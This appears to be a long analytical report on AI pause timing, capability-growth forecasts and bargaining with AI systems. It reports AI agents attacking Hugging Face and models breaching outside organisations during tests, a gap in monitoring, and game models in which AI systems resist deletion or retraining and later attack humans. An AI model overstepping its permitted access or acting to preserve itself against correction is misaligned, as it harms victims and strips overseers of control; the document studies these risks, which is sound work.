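An earlier model by Binder (2021), summarised by Bostrom, weighs the one-off risk of superintelligence against the background risk that humanity dies out from something else while waiting. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly background risk of extinction.

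Binder's rule has nearly the same form as Bostrom's but counts different deaths. For Bostrom, waiting means a loss of 2.5% a year, because individuals die. For Binder, the loss is only the yearly chance that everyone dies. If that chance is 0.1% and research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 1%, which takes nearly 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. Under Bostrom's rule, people would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. So most of the disagreement about timing comes from the moral question of which deaths to count, and better forecasts of AI would not settle it.

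Binder's rule can also favour haste if other dangers are large. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delaying superintelligence reduces total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, and increases it if that danger is relatively low.

In Jones's model, which the worked model drew on, people run AI every year at a constant risk and decide when to stop, while in Bostrom's they face the risk once and decide when to start. Bostrom reports that in Jones's 2024 version, people can accept a much higher total risk if AI also lowers death rates. So Jones and Bostrom agree that longer lives would justify much larger risks than higher incomes would.

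Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected strongly to its leaving out future generations. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have ended in extinction long ago. Another complained that the paper ignores things people care about now, such as their children having happy lives and the world not ending.

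Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex view, so it is worth working out separately. He does not claim it is correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He also noted that people want their parents to live as well as their children, which is a consideration on the other side. He said the desire for the world not to end belonged in a second analysis, of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had planned but set aside.

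One reader defended him by arguing that few people act as if they care much about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, and in a study by Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the simplest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is reasonable evidence that most people value future generations less than themselves, but even a smaller concern for them can change the answer. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and a yearly cut of 10%, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

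Another reader predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan without the assumptions behind them. The *Marginal Revolution* post "Optimal timing for superintelligence" (2026) quotes the abstract, which does mention the "person-affecting stance", but a reader who does not know the term could easily miss how much that stance leaves out.

The best launch date also differs among people alive today. Under Bostrom's formula, with the same 50% initial risk falling by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch after four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

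Bostrom rejects the objection that people who have reached 70 have already had a full life and gain little from more years. He argues that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

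### Longer lives without superintelligence

Waiting does much less harm if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they would face by waiting less than ten years today.

He also calculates the best pause if death rates fall to his post-AGI level as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. If the risk today is 80%, it rises from 2.2 years to 7.4 years, or to 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

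He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in an argument that relies heavily on people dying while they wait. He argues that little is likely to happen soon because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. When readers raised the issue, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, but said that it had been slow so far. That is a good answer for the next five years, but a weaker one for the next forty, which is how long the average person in his analysis has left to live. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, people could also keep using narrow AI for medical research.

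Near-AGI systems could also make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall. If the death rate doubled, the 2.2-year pause would shrink to 1.3 years.

### Whether people could still pause

Bostrom says that nobody can control timing the way his models assume. A short pause at the end works only if humans still control the system and rivals don't overtake them while they wait, and the models take both conditions for granted.

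In his models, AI causes a catastrophe only when people launch it, so a finished AGI can sit in a laboratory for a year without endangering anyone. Gan's calculations, by contrast, count the danger from models that are already running. The Hugging Face break-in in July shows that a system can do harm before release.

The response lag makes this worse, because if AGI is itself dangerous, people who wait for it to arrive before ordering a pause are already late.

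The benefit of rushing to AGI is therefore smaller than it seems. In the example where moving fast brings the launch forward by ten years, a person's chance of living to see it succeed is 72%, compared with 64% on the slow path. That advantage would disappear if hurrying raised the chance of losing control before the launch by 11 percentage points or more. An increase of that size is plausible, because safety researchers would have ten fewer years to prepare for the most dangerous stage.

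The strongest argument for a late pause is that researchers probably learn most from the real system. But window theory suggests they would be studying it when humans are least able to stop it. Bostrom's advice works best if AGI is dangerous mainly when people deploy it widely, and works badly if it becomes dangerous earlier.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The first is that the pause comes too early. If nothing bad happens and people decide the pause was pointless, they may refuse another one later, when it would have been more useful.

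Suppose that a pause at the end would cut the risk from 39% to 20%, as in the earlier example, and that there is a 60% chance that people will agree to it. If an early pause lowered that chance to 40%, it would add nearly 4 percentage points to the expected risk. An early pause would have to remove more risk than that to be worthwhile.

There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. OpenAI's summer pauses did not stop it from pausing again in September, but they followed obvious problems, so few people would have called them pointless. A long pause with no visible benefit would be a better test, and no company has tried one.

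Bostrom also fears that ignored warnings will discredit the people who gave them. In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Companies kept training them, and no catastrophe followed. Yet more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 about controlling the pace of AI development, so the earlier call does not seem to have done much lasting damage to the credibility of such warnings.

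A pause could also create an overhang. If it stops large training runs but chips and methods keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends. The evidence for these improvements is fairly good. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, three years of better methods would let the same chips do the work of 27 times as many. But developers could use the extra computing power for safety research instead, as in Gan's plan.

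Work may also move elsewhere, as MIRI's team expects if American companies stop alone. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but it applies just as much to Bostrom's pause at the end. So do several of his other worries, including cheating and exemptions that push AI into military hands. They are reasons to keep a pause short or make it international, but they don't show that a late pause is better than an early one.

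A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge might do the same, especially if they are neither old nor ill and have little personal reason to hurry. The unanimity rule in the draft agreement from MIRI's team would make a permanent pause more likely. The pauses of 2026 suggest the opposite problem, because companies resumed work within weeks.

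Enforcing a long pause might also require a system of control that moves the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues partly concede this when they express doubts about monitoring home computers.

The list also includes badly designed rules that add costs without reducing risk, an economic recession, a harsher race between countries, and political polarisation. Bostrom offers these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. He accepts that a failed campaign could also do some good, such as attracting more money for safety research.

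He thinks the risks depend on who pauses. If the leading company uses its lead to pause, it needs no new regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may become too bureaucratic or push work into the military. A strict worldwide ban avoids some of those problems but is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work.

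The kind of pause Bostrom finds most attractive is also the shortest. He says that any company's lead is a few months. In his example, a lead of about four months would cover only the first stage of safety progress, which lowers the risk from 39% to 27%. Lowering it to 20% would take the full 1.3 years, and for that a company would need its rivals to stop as well. For a close race between American and Chinese projects, he suggests that both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

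## The case for shrinking the window by agreement

The positions so far each pick a time to stop AI development. Another approach is to change the shift in power so that the timing matters less. If humans expected to be almost as secure in five years as they are now, they would lose little by waiting. Supporters want agreements that slow the shift or give the rising side less reason to exploit it. Some of these agreements would be between people, and others between people and AI systems.

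### How to make a window smaller

Van Evera lists cures for first-move advantages, such as making surprise attacks harder to hide, but gives no separate list for windows. He thinks windows are larger where conquest is easy, so strong defences should shrink them, and that arms races open windows, so limits on arms races should help too. For AI, better defence would mean securing power grids, banks and laboratories well enough that a more capable system gained little from its extra ability.

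He also asks whether disarmament could open dangerous windows, and how an arms agreement could equalise how fast each side could break out of it. A treaty on AI would face the same problem, because the country able to restart fastest would gain the most if the treaty collapsed.

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argues that rational sides may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. Sudden shifts have led to war more often. Goldstein's examples, taken from Levy, include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955.

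In the earlier two-period example, humans did better by fighting at once because their chance of winning was about to fall from 0.9 to 0.3. Suppose it falls only to 0.8. The AI side then expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a later fight, so humans can keep up to 0.9 in the second period. They also keep everything in the first period, worth 1, so they can get up to 1.9 in total, compared with 1.7 from fighting at once. Even if the AI side later sets the terms and leaves humans only the 0.7 they could get by fighting then, their total is 1.7, the same as from fighting at once.

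Slowing the decline in human power can help even if humans end up just as weak. Suppose the example lasts seven periods, each with a prize of 1, and in a war each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything still to be divided. Humans who fight at once then expect 6.3 − 0.7 = 5.6.

| Humans' chance of winning | Fighting at once | The most that peace can give humans |
|---|---|---|
| Drops from 0.9 to 0.3 after the first period | 5.6 | 3.4 |
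| Falls by 0.1 each period, from 0.9 to 0.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Drops to 0.8 after the first period and stays there | 5.6 | 6.4 |

In the gradual case, humans keep everything for four periods, and the AI side then receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, never doing better by fighting. Humans do only slightly better than they would in a war, though, and only because both sides lose a lot by fighting. If each side lost only 0.1 in total, humans would expect 6.2 from war and at most 5.5 from a gradual decline. A cap that keeps the shift small gives humans a much larger margin over war than a slow decline to the same low point.

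### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein's first remedy is better measurement, because two sides that disagree about who would win may be unable to find a deal that suits both. Suppose that in a single period humans put their chance of winning at 0.9, the AI side puts its own at 0.4, and fighting would reduce each side's expected gain by 0.1. Humans then expect 0.8 from fighting and the AI side expects 0.3. These add up to more than 1, so no division of a prize worth 1 can satisfy both. Goldstein wants researchers to build tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, run war games involving AI systems, and invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also wants AI systems to analyse evidence much as people do, so that the two sides reach similar estimates.

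His second remedy is for developers to cap how fast capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. This is the remedy that acts directly on the window, but it depends on the first, because developers cannot cap capability growth without measuring it.

Goldstein also wants to keep any conflict limited. Countries at war often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas, partly because each has cities and civilians that the other could harm in return. AI systems might have no cities or civilians. He suggests separating military AI systems from civilian ones, and even giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. The territory would create a border to respect, but it might also make its owner stronger, and Goldstein points out that land that strengthens its owner is unusually hard to bargain over.

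His last group of remedies gives AI systems a place in political institutions. They could become citizens of existing countries or have a democratic state of their own. He bases this on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. That finding comes from human societies, and applying it to voters who can copy themselves is a large step.

Two smaller proposals need no cooperation from AI systems. Developers could build systems with very different designs, which might find it harder to act together, and governments could tie each system to a particular country. Both would reduce the power that AI systems could use together, without making any single system less useful.

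### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property, and sue over harm done to them. The proposal is for systems of very roughly human ability whose goals differ from people's. Salib and Goldstein base it on safety and leave aside whether such systems are conscious.

The argument starts with a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. A company that deletes or retrains a system counts as attacking it. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

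Threatening to punish a dangerous system doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. It transfers something from humans to the AI side, so that a system does better by obeying than by rebelling. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to humans, they can give up 1,500 of it, and the AI side prefers obeying to fighting. If the attack is worth 3,999, no transfer works. The AI side needs at least 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. A system left alone would then attack. Humans would also have a reason to withdraw the right later, since it lowers their payoff.

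A pact not to attack has a different flaw. Whoever broke it might leave no court standing to enforce it.

Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to handle. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack's payoff of 5,000. Property rights let the system keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

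Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is too optimistic, because if each side values every trade slightly less than the one before, the total value has a ceiling. With a discount of more than 0.06% per trade, it never reaches 5,000. That limit is about 20% a year if the parties trade daily, which a patient party could easily stay under, but about 0.7% a year if they trade monthly, which few could. A system that thinks humans may delete it next year has a good reason to discount heavily, so the rights would have to be very secure before they changed its behaviour.

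Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour does better to pay an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might prefer to take the energy and let them starve.

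The evidence that trade reduces violence is reasonably good. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is all about people, who need roughly the same things from one another and can't become ten times stronger in a few years.

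The pair would not give AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, since any of these could shift power quickly or hide a shift. They consider political rights "probably superfluous", which conflicts with Goldstein's own proposal of citizenship.

Rights would also make duties enforceable, because a system with property has something to lose. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein think fines should reflect how much a violation helps a system escape control, even if no harm has occurred yet.

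### States that declined without fighting

Window theory predicts that declining states will be tempted to fight, but many have not fought. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) compares eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by share of world economic output and stayed down for at least five years.

The Belfer Center policy brief *Resurrecting Retrenchment* reports that 11 to 15 of 18 declining great powers retrenched, meaning they cut foreign commitments to fit their shrinking means. War broke out around the time the country fell in rank in one to four cases. Over five years, military spending rose by 2.2% in declining states and 8.4% in other great powers. Declining states were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Countries that declined faster tended to retrench more, whereas under window theory we would expect them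 to be more aggressive.

Six of the 15 states that retrenched regained their old rank, and none of those that refused to retrench did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second group may include only three states.

Parent calls decline "one of the biggest causes of peace" in the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*. He says declining states knew they would do badly if they started a conflict. This is a good reason for restraint once a state is too weak to win, but it does not apply to humans while they can still switch AI systems off.

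Another criticism, from Defense One (2018), is that the study gives every case equal weight, although losing the top position may be very different from dropping a place further down the ranking. Humans would be losing the top position. Britain also kept its own laws and government after the United States overtook it, but people overtaken by AI might not.

Retrenching states dropped risky commitments, and people could likewise keep AI systems out of roles where a failure would be hard to survive, such as controlling weapons or water supplies. But those states also relied on allies, and humans have no outside ally, except perhaps other AI systems they trust.

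### An AI side that expects to be much stronger

In Salib and Goldstein's game, the rewards for attacking stay the same no matter how long the two sides trade. A system that expected to become far stronger could keep its contracts for now and attack later, when it would be almost certain to win. An agreement with such a system might only postpone the conflict until humans had almost no chance of winning.

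Salib and Goldstein answer that a system would need to be extremely powerful before it could fight a war without risk and had nothing to gain from trade. Humans could also keep an attack risky with an off-switch that worked only some of the time, or with an emergency system for crippling the production of advanced chips. Losing those chips would probably hurt AI systems much more than people.

Research on states gives this some support. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) quotes the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson's theory that rising states prey less on a declining state that can still do them serious harm. But the chip system would have to work against an opponent trying to disable it, and the AI side would have strong reason to attack it first.

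They accept that rights could make things worse by letting a moderately powerful system buy its way to overwhelming power. But they think the benefits are greater, because in their model such a system would attack almost at once without rights, so granting them can only delay or prevent a war. This argument is persuasive only if war is that likely. They also say that banning such systems until people can make them safe might be wise, but that politics and international rivalry stand in the way. Their proposal is therefore best understood as a plan for a world in which nobody has managed a halt.

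The ban on self-improvement matters most here, and it amounts to Goldstein's cap in legal form. A cap does little good after the danger date, so it has to start early, and somebody has to decide whether to impose it now or choose a trigger. The rights raise the same timing problem. Salib and Goldstein want them in place by the time the first moderately powerful system arrives, but admit that people will struggle to tell when that is about to happen. They would rather grant rights too early than too late, although rights would be hard to take back once AI systems had become part of everyday life.

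This position depends on the others, but that weakens it less than it might seem to, because a cap gives up much less than a halt. People keep using existing systems and still get better ones, only more slowly. In the worked model, a constraint that removed half the risk and a tenth of the benefits was worth imposing in month 2, eight months before a full halt would have been due without it.

A cap also helps those who prefer to wait for a trigger. With a response lag of six months, slowing the doubling time of AI abilities from four months to seven would let regulators set the trigger at 55% of the dangerous level instead of 35%, so people could use more capable systems before a halt.

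The best reply is that developers and governments, not AI systems, would have to keep the promise. Fearon's commitment problem arises because the rising side will later be strong enough to break its word. A cap binds developers and governments, which have courts, inspectors and reputations, and it doesn't require anyone to trust an AI system. Agreement between rival countries is still very difficult, but they have limited their arms by treaty before, and nobody has made such a treaty with an AI system. The case for capping growth is therefore much stronger than the case for bargaining with AI systems directly.

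A cap could still fail suddenly, and the overhang that Bostrom fears after a pause would then cause the kind of abrupt shift that makes bargaining hardest. The agreement would therefore have to limit the stock of chips as well as their use, or make withdrawal slow. The draft from MIRI's team tries to do this by requiring a country to give up or disable its large clusters before it withdraws.

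## How fast capabilities grow and how late danger is noticed

The four positions differ mainly on how fast AI abilities will grow and whether people will notice a dangerous system while they can still stop it. Fast growth favours an early halt or a cap, and reliable warning favours waiting for a trigger.

Growth is the easier of the two to measure, though the measurements have got worse as the systems have improved.

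### Rival doubling times

Most of the figures come from METR's time horizons for software tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The faster figure is based on fewer models and a shorter period, so a few noisy measurements can change it more. The slower one includes years when companies trained much smaller models.

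In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months. It uses METR's time horizon at the stricter standard of an 80% success rate. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the slowest of these rates, about 7 at the middle one and 17 at the fastest.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. Only 31 of those tasks were long, and METR had measured human times for 5 of them and estimated the rest. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that the best models had nearly exhausted the test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports from her work at METR that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval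 of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, growing from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than 14 months.

METR has since added much longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to The Information's account of the update, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. No model met METR's standard on work that needs judgement.

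A work week is about 40 hours, so AI systems would already have passed the worked model's 39-hour trigger for the fastest growth, and would reach its 57-hour trigger for a four-month doubling time in about two months. Both triggers rest on an invented danger threshold, but they show how little time a six-month lag leaves to act.

Two people outside METR have checked its method this autumn. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. That is nearly five months of growth if horizons double every four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't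 test.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range during 2023 and 2024, so the 89-day figure probably overstates the pace somewhat.

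The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, provides a cross-check. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five points on the index have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own estimate is 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The check is not independent, because the five-point rule comes from METR's data, but a doubling time of four months looks like the best single estimate.

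### Test scores and ordinary work

Naam argues that none of these charts describes real work, because METR's tasks have clear right answers and work inside a company is messier. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

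Part of this gap was expected, because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers and an expert in the particular area might work up to ten times faster. But a 33-fold gap equals five doublings, which is 15 months of growth at the fastest rate, 20 months at the four-month rate and almost three years at the slowest. Choosing between test scores and ordinary work can therefore move the estimated danger date by more than a year, whichever doubling time is right. Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

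OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a less clear-cut picture. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Some of the change may come from staff giving the agents different tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

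Test scores are probably a better guide than ordinary work to when AI could do serious damage. An agent that fails two times in three is of little use in ordinary work, but an attacker can keep trying, and a break-in has a clear test of success, like METR's tasks. Ordinary work is probably the better guide to when humans could no longer halt AI, because keeping control while people try to take it back would need sustained judgement, where agents are still weak.

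### Whether AI is speeding up its own growth

If AI were accelerating AI research, a forecast that assumed a constant doubling time would underestimate capability growth. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

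Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up comes from using AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because a speed-up for one person doesn't produce an equal speed-up for a whole company. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

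Naam suggests instead that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The figures for the leading models as a group fit his view better, since 16.4 points a year is only 17% faster than 14.

A speed-up at one company looks likely, but outsiders can't determine its size or cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw nothing that would clearly block further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

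### How far the forecasts spread

Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's assessment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or AI will overthrow a government. Even most people who worry about such things think the danger is years away rather than months.

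thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. He also thinks that a plan which works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is a bad plan.

At the other end, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Part of the 20-year gap comes from the definition, because the institute asked about AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar than automating AI research. But people who agreed on the definition would still disagree by years.

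Past forecasts don't favour either side, because they have been too low for tests and too high for ordinary work. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this much too low, and the reported work week is at the top of her January range. But Naam finds that the original AI 2027 scenario, published by Kokotajlo's group in 2025, overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do today by a factor of more than 100.

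### Growing computing power and the life of an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying accounts for 81% of its progress at first. Copying slows as the gap closes, so in the model a leader that halts stays ahead for 12 months rather than six.

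If both countries pause, their AI capabilities stay fixed but they keep accumulating chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of it to use. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause to 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two.

The pause lasts only while inspections can deter cheating at a price both countries will pay. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if the other catches it and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability p of getting caught in time satisfies

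p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means p must be at least 32%. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, then p = 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. Inspections at rate m cost each country 27m. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The two limits meet when w is 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9.

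| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

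Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little. The payoffs also imply less danger than the takeoff scenario they accompany, in which racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. When Gan puts that risk into the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable. In that version, the pause can hold only between months 6 and 10.

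The 32% is also weak deterrence, since a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. A government that thought a rival's AI might kill everyone would want much better odds. The direction of the result seems solid, because time to respond shrinks whenever chips accumulate during a pause. That strengthens the case for limiting the stock of chips.

Gan also calculates when the leader should pause if it pauses alone and does safety research while the follower keeps racing. The takeoff again runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts.

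| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best month to begin the pause | 0 | 14.8 |
| Longest pause before the follower overtakes | 12.0 months | 11.9 months |
| Risk of catastrophe if both race | 80% | 87% |
| Risk with the best pause | 29% | 49% |

Gan's equations suggest why the date moves. After an early pause, the leader restarts with more chips and makes up much of the lost time. In the 36-month case, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end of the takeoff by only about two months, so the leader would hurry through the most dangerous stages with less time for safety research. Pausing at month 14.8 would delay the end by more than four months. Waiting also adds little danger in the slow case, because by then the leader has faced only about 2.5% of the total.

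In the 18-month case, waiting until month 14.8 would be a serious mistake, because AI would be almost halfway between the two milestones and the leader would already have run about a 27% risk of catastrophe. The opposite mistake, pausing at the start of a takeoff that turns out to be slow, would lose the equivalent of a little over two months of safety work at the normal pace. A government that could not tell which takeoff it was in should therefore lean towards pausing at the start. It probably couldn't tell, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

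This advice depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that safety knowledge never goes out of date. In Gan's earlier calculations, half of what researchers learned at the start went out of date, which favoured later pauses. The second is that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. If the follower's AI remained dangerous after the leader finished, the risk in the 18-month case would be 94% rather than 29%.

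### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

Gan's leader has to notice a secret programme before it can respond. The 2026 incidents offer some evidence on how long that takes, though the companies were watching their own systems, not a rival's.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The other cases took months to be reported or confirmed. An AI incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened on 18 June, and the Australian government received notice of it on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests since April. In September, Google confirmed an incident of its own from May.

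The table shows how much a system's time horizon would grow during each delay.

| Incident | Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| Medicare portal | 84 days | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's tests | 3 to 4 months | 2.0 to 2.5 times | 1.7 to 2.0 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
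| Google | 3 to 5 months | 2.1 to 3.3 times | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

For Hugging Face, the delay runs from the start of the attack until OpenAI identified its agents. For the others, it runs until disclosure. A company may notice a problem and stop the system well before disclosing it, so these delays are upper limits on how long noticing took.

However, the table can include only incidents that somebody noticed. If a few went unnoticed, the typical delay is longer than it looks. This is a realistic possibility, because METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring.

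The Hugging Face attack became public fastest, and it had a victim that noticed and spoke up. A model that quietly misbehaved inside its own developer's systems would have no such victim. OpenAI did better with its September incident, which it disclosed within a week.

A delay of three or four months takes up at least half of the six-month response lag in the worked model before anyone has made a decision. By then, people may also be investigating an old system. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If a problem in the first took three months to surface, the third would be finished or nearly finished by then.

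The same delay becomes more dangerous as Gan's window shrinks. Two years into a pause, a follower could catch up in 5.7 months, so a leader that took four months to notice would have less than two left to restart. A government's secret programme would presumably be harder to detect than something recorded in a company's own test logs.

### Models that recognise a test

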